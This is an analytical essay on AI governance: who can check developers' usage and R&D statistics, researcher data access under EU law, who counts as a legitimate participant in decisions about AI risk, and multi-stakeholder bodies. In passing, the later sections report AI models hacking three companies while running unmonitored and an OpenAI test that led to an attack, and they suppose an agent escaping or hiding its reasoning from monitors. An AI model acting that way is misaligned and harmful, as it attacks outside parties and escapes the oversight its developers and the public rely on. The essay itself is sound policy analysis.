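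Anthropic also linked usage records to a survey of about 9,700 users, which exposed a weakness in the older method. Managers made up 23% of the respondents, but only 4% of sessions involved tasks that O*NET assigns to managers. Anyone relying on the task data alone would badly underestimate how many managers use Claude, because managers mostly use it for other things. The survey has gaps too, since only 12% of the linked respondents were women and Anthropic excluded people with fewer than five recent sessions. Users who delegated most to Claude were the most optimistic about their pay and job security, but a survey of active users would probably miss people who lost a job to AI and stopped using it.

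OpenAI's main contribution is *How People Use ChatGPT*, a September 2025 working paper by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues. OpenAI describes it as the work of its own economic research team and David Deming, a Harvard economist, and puts the sample at 1.5 million conversations. Language models sorted users' messages into categories without anyone on the team reading them, and the team tested the sorting on public conversations. Nearly 80% of use fell under practical guidance, looking for information, or writing. Messages unrelated to work grew from 53% of the total to more than 70% in about a year.

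About 4% of messages to ChatGPT were about programming, while 37% of the queries in the first edition of Anthropic's study concerned computing and mathematical work. The two studies count different things, but the gap is far too large for that to be the only reason. Claude is also popular with programmers, and the OpenAI study left out accounts that companies buy for their staff, so neither company's users are representative of the workforce.

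Outsiders can check parts of both studies. Anthropic publishes the totals behind its charts, so economists can combine them with other data. Chatterji and colleagues printed the instructions they gave their classifiers, so anyone can try them on public conversations. But outsiders can't repeat the counts on a new sample of private conversations. *How people use ChatGPT, for work and not* (2025), a post on an economics blog, praises the care Chatterji's team took over privacy but notes that the team had privileged access because many of its members worked at OpenAI.

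### Payroll records

For *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford used monthly records from ADP, a company that runs the payroll for millions of American workers. They sorted occupations by how much of the work AI could do and followed employment by age. In the first edition, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13% relative to the least exposed, while employment of older workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown.

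That figure comes from comparing workers within the same firm at the same time, so a bad year for the whole firm cannot explain it, but other causes might. Technology companies hired too many people during the pandemic, and interest rates rose at about the time ChatGPT appeared. If firms responded to either by cutting junior programmers more than junior staff in other jobs, the data would look much the same. An update in August 2026 found no widespread displacement, but put employment of young workers in the most exposed jobs 19% below that of their peers. Pandemic hiring becomes a less convincing explanation as the gap keeps growing.

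The Stanford team used the public tables of the Anthropic Economic Index and needed no private data from an AI developer. Employment of young workers fell in occupations where people mostly used Claude to automate tasks, but not in those where they mostly used it to augment their work. The team could not have reached that result without Anthropic's release, even though the release contained only totals.

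| Source | What it can show | What it can't show | Can outsiders rerun it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Economic Index | Which tasks people give Claude, and how much of each they delegate | Effects on jobs; people who use other models or none | From the published totals, but not from the conversations |
| Chatterji and colleagues | What consumers use ChatGPT for | Use through company accounts; effects on jobs | They can test the classifiers, but not recount the messages |
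| The Stanford payroll study | Who is losing ground, by age and occupation | Whether a given employer uses AI, or for what | Only with access to ADP's records |

The obvious next step is to link the two kinds of record, so that economists can see whether a firm that starts using AI heavily then hires fewer juniors. Anthropic has done this for itself. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that the company was hiring for a smaller share of junior technical positions as its use of agents grew. By August the interactive agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. The finding fits the payroll evidence well, but Anthropic is a fast-growing company with unusual staff and an interest in showing what its product can do, so other employers may not show the same pattern.

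Studying ordinary firms would require matching the accounts of developers' business customers to payroll or tax records. The US Census Bureau lets approved researchers analyse confidential records in secure facilities and checks their results before release. A developer could deposit usage records on the same terms without publishing anybody's conversations. Independent economists could then run analyses that the developer hadn't thought of or didn't want.

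### Checking the claim that Claude leads 26% of the work

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. This may be the most important economic statistic any developer has published, because it bears on how soon AI might improve itself with little human help. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it published the measurements because the public needs more information as the world considers slowing AI development.

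The figure uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI, which runs from level 0, where AI plays no part, to level 5, where it works with no human involved. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that at level 3 AI does large parts of a task under close direction, while at level 4 it completes most of a task from a general instruction and a person supervises. "Leads" means level 4. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5. Anthropic's models produced these numbers by rating the company's internal work records, including Slack messages. BusinessToday's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky.

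An outside statistician who wanted to check the figure would need:

- a description of all the work the sample was meant to represent, because agents leave a written record of everything they do and people talking in a corridor don't;
- the weights, which determine whether a month-long project counts for more than a ten-minute repair;
- the rating instructions and the version of the model that applied them, for both February and August;
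- a random sample of the same records, rated by independent people who haven't seen the model's answers;
- the margin of error, and the result under other reasonable weights;
- some measure of what staff would have worked on without AI.

The human ratings matter a great deal, because fairly small mistakes at the boundary between levels 3 and 4 can move the figure a long way. Suppose that exactly 90% of the work belongs at one of these levels, and that the model recognises nine in ten pieces of level 4 work. Call the true percentage of level 4 work a, and let e be the share of level 3 work that the model wrongly promotes. Then

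26 = 0.9a + e(90 − a).

| Level 3 work wrongly promoted | True share that Claude leads |
|---|---|
| None | 29% |
| One piece in ten | 21% |
| One piece in five | 11% |

The low February figure limits how much of the rise such mistakes can explain. If half the work was already at level 3 in February, a model that rated one in five of those pieces too high would have produced a figure of at least 10%, but the figure was less than 1%. If Anthropic used the same model and instructions both times, and level 3 work was already common in February, most of the increase is probably real. If the August ratings came from a newer model that tends to rate work higher, the real increase could be much smaller than the reported one.

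Even a perfectly accurate 26% would be hard to interpret. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog objects to measuring the fraction of work done by AI because having AI changes what work a company does. For example, a company's staff might complete 100 pieces of work a month. If the company then has agents run 35 small experiments that nobody would have bothered with before, the agents lead 35 of 135 pieces, or 26%, even though the staff's work hasn't changed. The percentage would be the same whether the extra experiments were valuable or nearly worthless.

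Anthropic plans to let embedded evaluators monitor these measures. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reports that the company thinks other developers could produce the same index and have outsiders validate it. Outside review has already been useful on this subject. METR objected to the sample size and framing of the staff survey in Anthropic's earlier risk report, and to how finely its questions distinguished between answers.

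The obstacle is that reviewers can't pass on everything they see, as Anthropic's redactions in November showed. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, which is a good reason to let more people try to interpret it. The items on the statistician's list should be easier to share, because rating instructions, weights and the rate of agreement between human and machine raters would teach a competitor very little about building a better model.

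### Economists who work for developers

Economists who want more than tables can take a job at a developer. When Anthropic launched its Institute in March 2026, it announced that the economist Anton Korinek would join while on leave from the University of Virginia. It also hired Zoë Hitzig, a co-author of the ChatGPT study, to connect its economic research to model training.

Korinek's group has since published a model of the American economy in 2030. Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future* lets readers enter how capable they expect AI to become and see the results. In scenarios where growth at most doubles, unemployment stays within its historical range. In those where growth is faster than ever before, society becomes far richer, but knowledge workers' wages and job prospects suffer. A company that wanted only reassuring research would have been unlikely to publish the second result.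 Readers can also inspect and change the assumptions, so they need to trust Anthropic much less here than they do for the 26%.

Research that depends on private data is more vulnerable to pressure from the researchers' employer. Tom Cunningham, another co-author of the ChatGPT study, left OpenAI in September 2025 and later joined METR. In December 2025, Wired reported that he had told colleagues in a parting message about a growing tension between doing rigorous analysis and serving as the company's advocacy arm. Unnamed sources also told Wired that OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish research on AI's economic harms.

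OpenAI's spokesman replied that the team does rigorous work on where benefits are emerging and where disruption may arise. In an internal memo after Cunningham left, Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, argued that OpenAI should build solutions to hard problems as well as publish research about them. His position is reasonable for a company, but it would give managers a respectable reason to hold back a paper that describes a problem without solving it. The charge that OpenAI suppressed findings is not well established, because nobody has publicly identified a study that it blocked.

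Hitzig left OpenAI too, in February 2026, and wrote in the New York Times that she objected to its plans for advertising in ChatGPT. Economists of this standing can find other work, which gives them some independence, and Korinek has a professorship to return to. But they can't take the data with them when they leave. Developers could make their economists more credible by publicly registering the questions and methods of each study before it starts. Outsiders would then know to ask about any study that never appeared.

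### When social media companies opened their data

Academics had a similar experience with Facebook. In 2018 Gary King of Harvard and Nathaniel Persily of Stanford founded Social Science One. They planned for independent scholars to choose research projects and for Facebook to supply the data without any right to approve the results. The data took so long to arrive that the foundations funding the research threatened to withdraw. In February 2020 Facebook released figures on 38 million web addresses that people had shared, with random noise added to protect users' privacy.

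The data was also wrong. In 2021 Fabio Giglietto, of the University of Urbino, noticed that it didn't match Facebook's own published report on its most viewed content. Facebook then admitted that it had left out about half of its American users, those whose political leanings it could not detect. Researchers had worked with the data for well over a year. Nobody outside Facebook could have checked it directly, and Giglietto found the error only because the company had published overlapping numbers. Anthropic's and OpenAI's tables could contain similar mistakes, and competing or overlapping releases would make any errors easier to find.

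Meta, Facebook's parent company, gave academics better terms for a set of studies of the 2020 American election. The outside scholars took no money from the company, registered their plans in advance and had the final say over what the papers said, but Meta's employees handled the raw data. The project's official observer, Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, published his assessment in *Science* in 2023. He considered the research rigorous and trustworthy but did not think the arrangement, which he called "independence by permission", should be a model for others. The academics could ask only about data they knew existed, and Meta's staff knew far more about what data there was.

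One of the experiments shows how much the missing knowledge can matter. For three months around the election, some users saw posts in chronological order instead of the order Facebook's algorithm chose. They saw more material from untrustworthy sources, and their political attitudes did not measurably change. In 2024, Chhandak Bagchi, Przemyslaw Grabowicz and colleagues pointed out in *Science* that Meta had made 63 emergency changes to its algorithm around the election. They estimated that these changes had cut the share of misinformation in people's feeds by about a quarter. The experiment had therefore compared the chronological feed with a version of the normal feed that contained less misinformation than usual. The original team stood by its findings, which may well be correct for those months but are a poor guide to how the algorithm behaves the rest of the time.

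AI developers change their products even more often. A new default model, a lower price or a stricter filter can alter what people use a chatbot for within days, and an economist who doesn't know about the change may mistake its effect for a change in the economy. Usage data should come with a dated log of such changes. Companies can also easily end voluntary access, as Meta did in August 2024 when it closed CrowdTangle, a tool that researchers and journalists had used for years to see what was spreading on its platforms.

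### A legal right to data in Europe

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal right to some data, so they depend less on companies' goodwill. It applies to online platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large, which requires at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers apply to the company for data that is already public, such as posts and view counts, and to a national regulator for internal data. The regulator checks that they belong to a research organisation, are independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, can keep the data secure and will publish their results free of charge. If it approves the request, it orders the company to provide access. The company can object that it doesn't have the data or that access would endanger security or trade secrets, but it must then propose an alternative,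 and the regulator decides.

This procedure does more than any voluntary scheme has to solve the problem Wagner identified, because the company no longer chooses the researchers or the questions. But it has been slow, and the detailed rules for internal data took effect only in October 2025. Companies have resisted giving access even to public data. In October the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made such access too burdensome, and in December it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers. This suggests that companies will fight harder over internal records.

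Article 40 covers AI only in limited cases. It applies to AI features inside services that the Commission has already designated, such as Grok, the chatbot built into X. The Commission opened an investigation of X over Grok in January 2026. It is less clear whether Article 40 will apply to ChatGPT. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search function had about 120 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to September 2025, well above the threshold for designation, and the Commission began to consider whether to designate it. Designation might still cover only the search function, not the rest of the chatbot.

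A request for internal data must also concern systemic risks in the EU, such as the spread of illegal content or threats to elections, public health and fundamental rights. A study of whether chatbots mislead voters would clearly qualify. An economist studying whether law firms were hiring fewer trainees would struggle to show that the question concerned any of these risks. Nobody could use Article 40 to check Anthropic's 26% either, because the relevant records concern the company's own research process rather than a service it offers to the public.

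## Who counts as a legitimate participant

A *legitimate participant* is a person or body with a justified claim to take part, and what justifies the claim depends on what the participant would be doing. A regulator that vets a researcher under the Digital Services Act doesn't ask whether she could lose her job because of a decision, or whether anybody elected her, because those questions would be odd for a research permit. They would be reasonable to ask about the members of a body that decided whether a developer could start a dangerous training run.

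People can take part in a discussion of risk in three roles. They can supply evidence, as an employee does by handing over logs. They can interpret the evidence to work out how dangerous a system is. Or they can decide what to do, including how much risk to accept. Someone entitled to one role is not necessarily entitled to another. A nurse who notices a chatbot giving dangerous advice has valuable evidence, even if she can't say what went wrong inside the model. An engineer who can explain the fault has no special right to decide how much danger her patients should face.

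People usually claim a place in the discussion on one of six grounds: expertise, being affected, being subject to the decision, democratic authorisation, independence from the developers, or being trustworthy with secrets.

### Expertise

*The Third Wave of Science Studies* (Collins and Evans, 2002) starts from a dilemma about technical decisions. A government risks paralysis if it refers them to the widest possible democratic process, but invites popular opposition if it relies only on the best experts. Collins and Evans thought sociologists had shown that people without scientific qualifications can have useful technical knowledge, but had not explained how far participation in these decisions should extend.

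Their answer distinguishes *contributory expertise* from *interactional expertise*. People with the first know enough to do the work, while people with the second can't do it but can question those who do and follow their answers. Formal qualifications are a poor guide to either. For example, after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, radioactive fallout contaminated the hills of Cumbria, in north-west England. The local farmers had contributory expertise because they knew how their sheep behaved and how rainwater moved across the land, and had lived near a nuclear plant for decades, but the government's scientists were reluctant to take their advice.

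Collins and Evans accept that some people are experts without being certified, but they place these experts in small specialist groups and don't count everyone as an expert. They treat scientists outside their own specialism as ordinary citizens. By this standard, a famous physicist has no better claim than any other citizen to interpret tests of an AI model.

The main difficulty in AI is that most people with contributory expertise in training frontier models work for the companies that sell them. If only that expertise qualified people to take part, most participants would be developers. But the people who know how AI affects a translation agency or a school mostly work outside those companies. Two groups can combine their knowledge even if only one understands the other's work, and Collins and Evans make that group responsible for combining it properly. If neither group understands the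 other's work, someone else has to translate. American AIDS campaigners learned the language of clinical trials to represent the wider community to the scientists.

Governments have to choose their experts before scientists agree, so they can't wait to see who was right. This problem is severe for the risk of losing control of AI, because nobody has a proven record of controlling systems more capable than people.

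People without technical expertise can judge whether an expert seems honest and whether her claims are consistent or suspiciously self-serving. The Cumbrian farmers had dealt with the nuclear plant's managers for years and had reasons to doubt them that an outside scientist would have lacked. A summary can omit the information people need to make these judgments. Collins and Evans observe that people just outside a scientific dispute often become certain sooner than the scientists in it, because they hear only a simplified account. An official who reads only the conclusion of a system card may be more confident in the tests than the people who ran them.

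### Being affected, or being subject to the decision

The *all-affected principle* holds that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) traces it to a maxim in the Roman emperor Justinian's law code that what touches all must be approved by all. The political scientist Robert Dahl thought it was probably the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find. He also mentioned a friend in Latin America who had said, half seriously, that his people should take part in US elections because the results affected them.

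The principle has obvious appeal for AI, since a developer in San Francisco can put a translator in Lisbon out of work. But the philosopher Robert Goodin has argued that it widens almost without limit. Goodin (2011), in *Democratically Binding*, restates the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Which people a decision affects depends on which option wins, so nobody can draw up the list of voters by waiting for the result.
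2. Counting everyone affected by the options on the agenda isn't enough, because whoever writes the agenda could exclude people by leaving out the options that matter to them.
3. The voters must therefore include everyone whom any possible decision on any possible agenda would probably affect.
4. That is almost everybody in the world.
5. Including the rest costs nothing, because people with no interest at stake will vote at random.

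Goodin concludes that, ideally, everybody should be entitled to vote on everything in one global democracy. He accepts that this may be politically impossible, and perhaps undesirable in the world as it is.

The point about agendas matters even to someone who doesn't want a world election. The translator has little at stake if a company asks only whether to release a model this month or next, but a great deal if it asks whether to build the model at all.

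Extra voters can change the outcome even when they vote at random, which weakens the claim that including them does no harm. Suppose a proposal affects 100 people, who support it by 60 to 40, and another 10,000 people vote by tossing a coin. The typical gap between yes and no among 10,000 coin tosses is about 100 (the square root of 10,000), five times the affected group's majority of 20. The coin tosses would overturn that majority about 42% of the time. Goodin can reply that hardly anyone is unaffected on his view, but the slightly affected could still outvote the people with most to lose.

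Future people are the hardest case, because they have a large stake in whether humanity survives and can't vote. Goodin considers appointing guardians for them, as courts do for people who cannot act for themselves. Guardians have to know the interests of the people they represent and be willing to put those interests ahead of their own. A developer who claims to speak for future generations should have to meet both requirements, and the second is difficult for anyone who owns shares in the company.

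The entry on democracy in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy doubts that the all-affected principle is a genuine principle, partly because "having a say" is so vague. When American factories cause acid rain in Canada, Canadians can negotiate for less pollution or for compensation. If the negotiations are fair and effective, Canadians have a say without voting in American elections. Britain regained its testers' access to American models in a similar way, through weeks of talks. But Britain has a well-regarded testing institute and can offer a royal reception, and most countries have less to bargain with.

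Influence can also take milder forms than a vote. Fung and Gray mention speaking at a hearing, belonging to a union, and rules that require decision-makers to review the effects on absent people. Some versions of the principle make people's influence proportional to how much a decision affects them, as when a parent–teacher association admits only a school's own parents and teachers. Proportional influence would favour different people for different risks. The translator would have more say than a retired banker about lost jobs, but everyone alive would have a roughly equal claim over a risk of human extinction.

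A narrower rule, the *all-subjected principle*, gives a say to people whom a decision coerces or places under a duty. This is awkward for AI because an order to pause training binds the developer, who would then have the best claim to help write it, while someone the model might harm would have none. Pollution raises the same difficulty, since it harms people without coercing them or placing them under a duty.

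The all-subjected principle doesn't always keep the group small either. In a chapter of *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination* (Fung and Gray, 2024), Goodin points out that states claim the right to prosecute foreigners abroad for terrorism or for counterfeiting the state's currency. Such laws apply to people everywhere, so the principle would give people everywhere a say in making them.

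### Democratic authorisation

Legislators can claim a place in the discussion because voters chose them, and officials because an elected government appointed them. This basis for participation fits existing institutions best. Song argues in *The boundary problem in democratic theory* that the boundaries of the state should set the boundaries of the voting public. She thinks theories based on who is affected or coerced pay too little attention to the conditions democracy needs, including political equality and enough solidarity for people to govern themselves together.

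Song's argument differs from the affinity principle, which is Valentini's term in *Who Should Decide?* for the view that people who feel they belong together should decide together. Goodin objects that if a community may define its own membership, democracy itself provides no reason to give women or the working class the vote. The objection would also apply to AI researchers who thought the field should decide its own future.

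Erman and Furendal argue in *The Democratization of Global AI Governance and the Role of Tech Companies* that technology companies have no democratic authorisation. The companies do have *epistemic authority*, because they are trusted to judge what counts as knowledge about AI, and *market authority*, which comes from their economic power. Campaign groups and charities have *moral authority*, because they exist to promote goals that people generally think are good. None of these kinds of authority entitles an organisation to decide on other people's behalf. To do that, it must be what Erman and Furendal call a *democratic agent*, authorised directly by voters or indirectly by a body that voters chose. When governments invite technology companies to help make rules, the companies represent only themselves.

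Companies can still be *agents of democracy* if they strengthen values such as transparency and accountability and aren't merely trying to win customers' trust. Private organisations can also gain authorisation. For example, the Geneva Conventions give the International Committee of the Red Cross a mandate to monitor how states apply humanitarian law. Erman and Furendal think that bodies with moral authority, and possibly those with epistemic authority, might one day receive similar mandates for AI. An evaluator like METR could be a candidate, but for now it works inside companies with their permission.

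Their argument is about who may decide, and it gives no reason to stop developers from supplying or explaining evidence. It does imply that a meeting between officials and developers doesn't count as consulting the public, however frank the developers are.

Political scientists often describe such differences with terms that Fritz Scharpf and Vivien Schmidt developed for the European Union. *Input legitimacy* comes from people's influence over a decision, and *output legitimacy* from how well the decision serves them. *Throughput legitimacy* comes from the quality of the process in between, including its openness and accountability. A small scientific panel whose advice prevents a disaster can claim output legitimacy. A developer that publishes its evidence and explains its redactions improves throughput legitimacy. Schmidt argues that more input can sometimes compensate for poorer output,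 and vice versa, but that a good process can't make up for a lack of either. A well-run consultation that could not have changed anything is therefore still participation-washing.

Output legitimacy, which means judging an institution by its results, works best when people agree about the goal. Almost everyone wants to avoid extinction, so a body that reliably prevented it would have a strong claim to be obeyed. People disagree much more about how many jobs to risk for faster medical research. Erman and Furendal object that judging AI governance only by its results treats the agenda as settled and ignores who set it. In *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Tallberg, Erman, Furendal and colleagues (2023) want a democratic theory to cover both the procedure and the outcome.

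*The Democratic Challenges Facing the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Erman and Furendal, 2025) argues that who should have a say depends on why we value democracy. If we value it mainly because it produces better decisions, people with relevant knowledge have the strongest claim. If we value it because people have a right to shape the rules they live under, someone who knows nothing about AI has as strong a claim as an expert.

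The main difficulty with authorisation is that a government usually gets it only from voters in its own country. For example, the US government asked developers to keep new models from Britain's testers, but British people had no vote in electing that government.

### Independence and trustworthiness with secrets

Independence from the developers and the ability to keep a secret are better understood as qualifications that someone with another claim to take part may also need. Millions of people have both, so having them doesn't by itself entitle anyone to join the discussion.

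Auditors need independence more than other participants do, but it is easy to lose. Dean Ball, who called for more disclosure before he advised the White House, now leads OpenAI's work on "strategic futures". His opinions may not have changed, but outsiders have a new reason to discount them. Excluding everyone with such a history would remove many of the people who understand both governments and developers. Disclosing that history is usually enough when someone supplies evidence, but not when they judge a former employer.

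Governments have long vetted people before admitting them to secret discussions. In AI, the company that owns the secret often does the vetting, and it has an interest in finding its critics untrustworthy. Outsiders still can't tell whether OpenAI was right to distrust the three safety researchers it dismissed. An official body with published criteria and a right of appeal could vet people more fairly.

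Secrecy can also make it hard for a participant to be both independent and informed. She may have to sign a developer's confidentiality agreement to see anything worth discussing, and signing gives the developer some control over what she can say.

### Testing the grounds on six people

Suppose the US government has to decide whether a developer may begin a training run that could greatly speed up AI research. Six people ask to see the developer's risk analysis and take part in the discussion.

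| Candidate | Expertise | Affected | Subject to the decision | Authorised | Independent of the developer | Trusted with secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own researcher | Strong on the model | Yes, including through pay and shares | Yes, a ban would stop her work | No | No | Yes, while the company trusts her |
| A contracted evaluator | Strong on testing | As much as most people | No | No | Partly, since he needs the company's permission | Yes, under contract |
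| A labour economist who refuses a confidentiality agreement | Strong on jobs, weak on the model | As much as most people | No | No | Yes | Not by the developer |
| A security official | Varies | As much as most people | No | Yes, by an elected government | Usually | Yes |
| A trade unionist | Strong on members' work | Members may lose their jobs | No | By members only | Usually | Rarely |
| A scientist from a rival country | Strong | As much as most people | No | Not by Americans | Yes, but perhaps not of her own government | No |

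No candidate qualifies on every ground, and using any one ground alone gives a strange result. Expertise on the model favours the researcher whose company wants to go ahead. Authorisation would make the official the only participant, even though the official might not understand the evidence. Being affected favours the trade unionist if the danger is unemployment, but gives the candidates nearly equal claims if the danger is a catastrophe.

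The three roles make the choice easier. The developer's researcher should supply evidence and help interpret it, but she shouldn't have a vote on her employer's plans. The evaluator should also help interpret the evidence, and his contract should be published so that readers know what he wasn't allowed to say. Of the six, only the official has a claim to decide, and even she should act under a law passed by elected representatives.

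The economist can interpret anything the developer publishes, and her refusal to sign makes her a useful check on the people who did. To see confidential records, she would have to promise to protect them, but she could make that promise to a statistics agency such as the Census Bureau instead of the developer, if developers deposited their records there.

The trade unionist can report how employers are using AI, and can insist that the analysis covers jobs. Jack Clark's call to listen to labour and religious groups supports giving her both roles. She also has a claim to bargain over how employers treat her members, but she can't decide for the whole country, because only her members chose her.

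Scientists from rival countries are the hardest participants to decide on. Showing them the training methods could help their governments catch up. But if the United States wanted China to slow down too, Chinese scientists would have to be convinced that the danger was real, and they would be unlikely to take an American company's word for it. In 1958, scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva to work out how to detect nuclear tests, without exchanging bomb designs. AI scientists could similarly compare ways of measuring danger while keeping their training methods secret.

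### Who takes part now

Company employees have recently played an unusually large part in the discussion. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier developers signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, which Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories warned that automated AI research might accelerate progress beyond people's ability to understand or control the systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace AI development deliberately. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

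The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter. A count taken one evening found 546 signatories at Anthropic (9.8% of its staff), 350 at OpenAI (3.3%) and 199 at Google and Google DeepMind (1.9%). The percentages are rough because the staff totals came from LinkedIn, and those totals include people who have nothing to do with research. Few if any signatories seem to have come from xAI.

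A signature from someone who trains frontier models is useful evidence about the danger, because she has seen things outsiders haven't and her employer profits from speed. But the letter doesn't show what most employees think, since most didn't sign. Even a unanimous letter would not have authorised the companies to set the pace for everyone else. Some signatories accepted this, including Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, who wrote that decisions about the pace of progress should go through democratic processes, which are impossible if the public and policymakers lack the information they need.

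The wording also limits what outsiders can learn from the letter. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about AI for many years, complained that it softened the message. He suspected that readers would take "emerging risks" to mean models that break out of test environments and hack other companies, while signatories meant AI that could replicate, improve itself and crush humanity. Mowshowitz agrees that the phrase was deliberately ambiguous, and thinks this was right because it attracted more signatures. The ambiguity may have been good politics, but it makes the letter a poor record of expert opinion. The public would learn more from an anonymous survey of how likely each employee thinks various outcomes are.

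Company scientists and academics analysed the same risk together in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, published on 28 September. An intelligence explosion is a runaway process in which AI systems build ever better AI systems. *We can't trust them completely* (Gioino, 2026) identifies the lead author as Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI. His co-authors included Pachocki and Clark from the companies, the academics Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and Sam Manning, also of GovAI.

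The next day, Chan and Manning criticised the companies at a press briefing in Washington. Chan said outsiders couldn't completely trust developers to tell them about the safety of their models. He said that companies run new models internally before much safety testing and without important safeguards, and that their published tests may not reflect how they use the models. He thought missing safeguards may have contributed to recent incidents, though he didn't name one. OpenAI had already admitted that it deliberately left safeguards off in the test that led to the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic had admitted that its models were running without their public monitoring when they hacked three companies.

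Writing with company scientists evidently didn't silence Chan and Manning, which suggests that collaboration doesn't always co-opt outsiders. But the paper was about a future danger, and they complained about present conduct separately. Everyone who signs a joint paper must agree to its contents, so it may leave out the points on which company scientists and outsiders differ most. Authors could print their disagreements in the paper, as judges publish dissents.

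International meetings include a wider but still uneven range of participants. In 2023, 28 countries and the EU signed the declaration at Britain's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, but only three of the countries were African and two Latin American. The British government's list of participants included dozens of companies and dozens of universities and civil society groups, but no trade union. More than 100 organisations, including Britain's Trades Union Congress, complained in an open letter that the summit had marginalised the communities and workers most affected by AI.

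In 2024 the UN's advisory body on AI looked at seven major international AI governance initiatives outside the UN and found that seven countries took part in all of them, while 118, mostly in the global South, took part in none. The UN has since created a scientific panel of 40 experts, no more than two of whom may share a nationality or an employer. This rule can't give members access to frontier models, so a member from Kenya will probably still depend on what American and Chinese developers publish.

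Polls give little reason to think the public would happily leave the decisions to companies or governments. In a 2024 survey by the Pew Research Center, 59% of American adults had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 62% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it effectively. The AI experts Pew surveyed were nearly as doubtful, at 55% and 53%. In a 2025 Gallup survey, about seven in ten Americans wanted independent experts to test AI systems for safety, though this doesn't necessarily mean they want those experts to decide what happens next.

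People in other countries trust the US government even less to regulate AI. When Pew asked people in 25 countries in 2025 whom they trusted to regulate AI effectively, the median was 53% for the EU, 37% for the United States and 27% for China. All these surveys came before the incidents of summer 2026, which may have changed people's minds. Low trust makes people less likely to accept a burdensome decision from an institution, though it doesn't prove that the institution is unfit to decide.

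### Small groups and large ones

A small expert group sees more of the evidence and can act quickly. A dozen cleared scientists can meet on the day an agent escapes. The group may also be more accurate. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet worked out how often the majority of a group answers a yes-or-no question correctly if the members judge independently. The table applies his formula to groups of different sizes and skill, and the last row shows a group whose members don't judge independently.

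| Group | How often each member is right | How often the majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| 5 experts | 70% | 84% |
| 101 people with a little knowledge | 55% | 84% |
| 101 people whom somebody has slightly misled | 45% | 16% |
| 5 experts who all repeat the same source | 70% | 70% |

Five good experts do as well as 101 people whose judgments are only slightly more accurate than a coin flip, and they are easier to vet. But the experts lose their advantage over a single expert if they all rely on the same summary from the developer. A small group therefore needs its own access to the evidence, and members who are likely to make different mistakes. Adding a sixth scientist with the same training and contacts would help much less than adding an economist, or someone who has run a hospital's computer system during a cyberattack.

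Condorcet's formula also requires a question with a right answer, such as whether a model can hide its reasoning from its monitors. Technical knowledge is much less of an advantage in deciding how much risk of catastrophe to accept for faster medical progress, because that question has no right answer. This is a good reason to keep the group that interprets secret evidence fairly small while giving far more people influence over how much risk to accept.

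Wide inclusion can improve the analysis too. The Cumbrian farmers knew things the scientists needed to know, and METR's investigators learned of many new considerations after more of their peers could read the material. A small group that doesn't ask teachers about chatbots will probably miss things only teachers have noticed. People are also more likely to accept a decision with major drawbacks, such as a pause that delays new medicines, if they had some part in making it.

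Most members of a large group won't have time to study the evidence, and well-funded interests can organise those who do. Citizens' panels try to avoid this by giving a small random sample of the public time to learn. Large groups are also slow, which matters if AI research accelerates as quickly as the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* fear. Some supporters of the letter would start with a small group of countries, and Mowshowitz's post includes the suggestion that the United States and China would be enough at first. That might be the fastest way to get an agreement, but most of the people affected would have no part in setting its terms.

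A legislature could reduce the conflict by deciding in advance what a small group may do in an emergency. It might let a panel of scientists and officials halt a training run for 30 days and require elected representatives to approve anything longer. The panel could then act on evidence it couldn't publish, but it would have a month to produce a version of that evidence that other people could judge.

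## Models of governance by many parties

A panel that could halt a training run would need members, access to evidence and some way to enforce its orders. Attempts to build such bodies are usually called *multi-stakeholder governance*, in which companies, governments, experts and civil society all hold a formal place. The term covers anything from an annual conference to an organisation that can take away a company's business, and most experience with it comes from outside AI. These bodies differ in who sits on them, who chose the members, what evidence they see and what they can decide.

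### Governing internet addresses

The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers, or ICANN, is a Californian nonprofit founded in 1998 to coordinate the internet's names and addresses. It decides, for instance, whether a web address ending like .africa should exist and who may run it. ICANN's board has 16 voting members, drawn from business, academia and civil society, and four liaisons who can't vote. A nominating committee fills eight of the seats, according to BTW Media. The bodies for internet addresses, country endings (such as .uk) and generic endings (such as .com) fill two each, ordinary users fill one, and the president holds the last.

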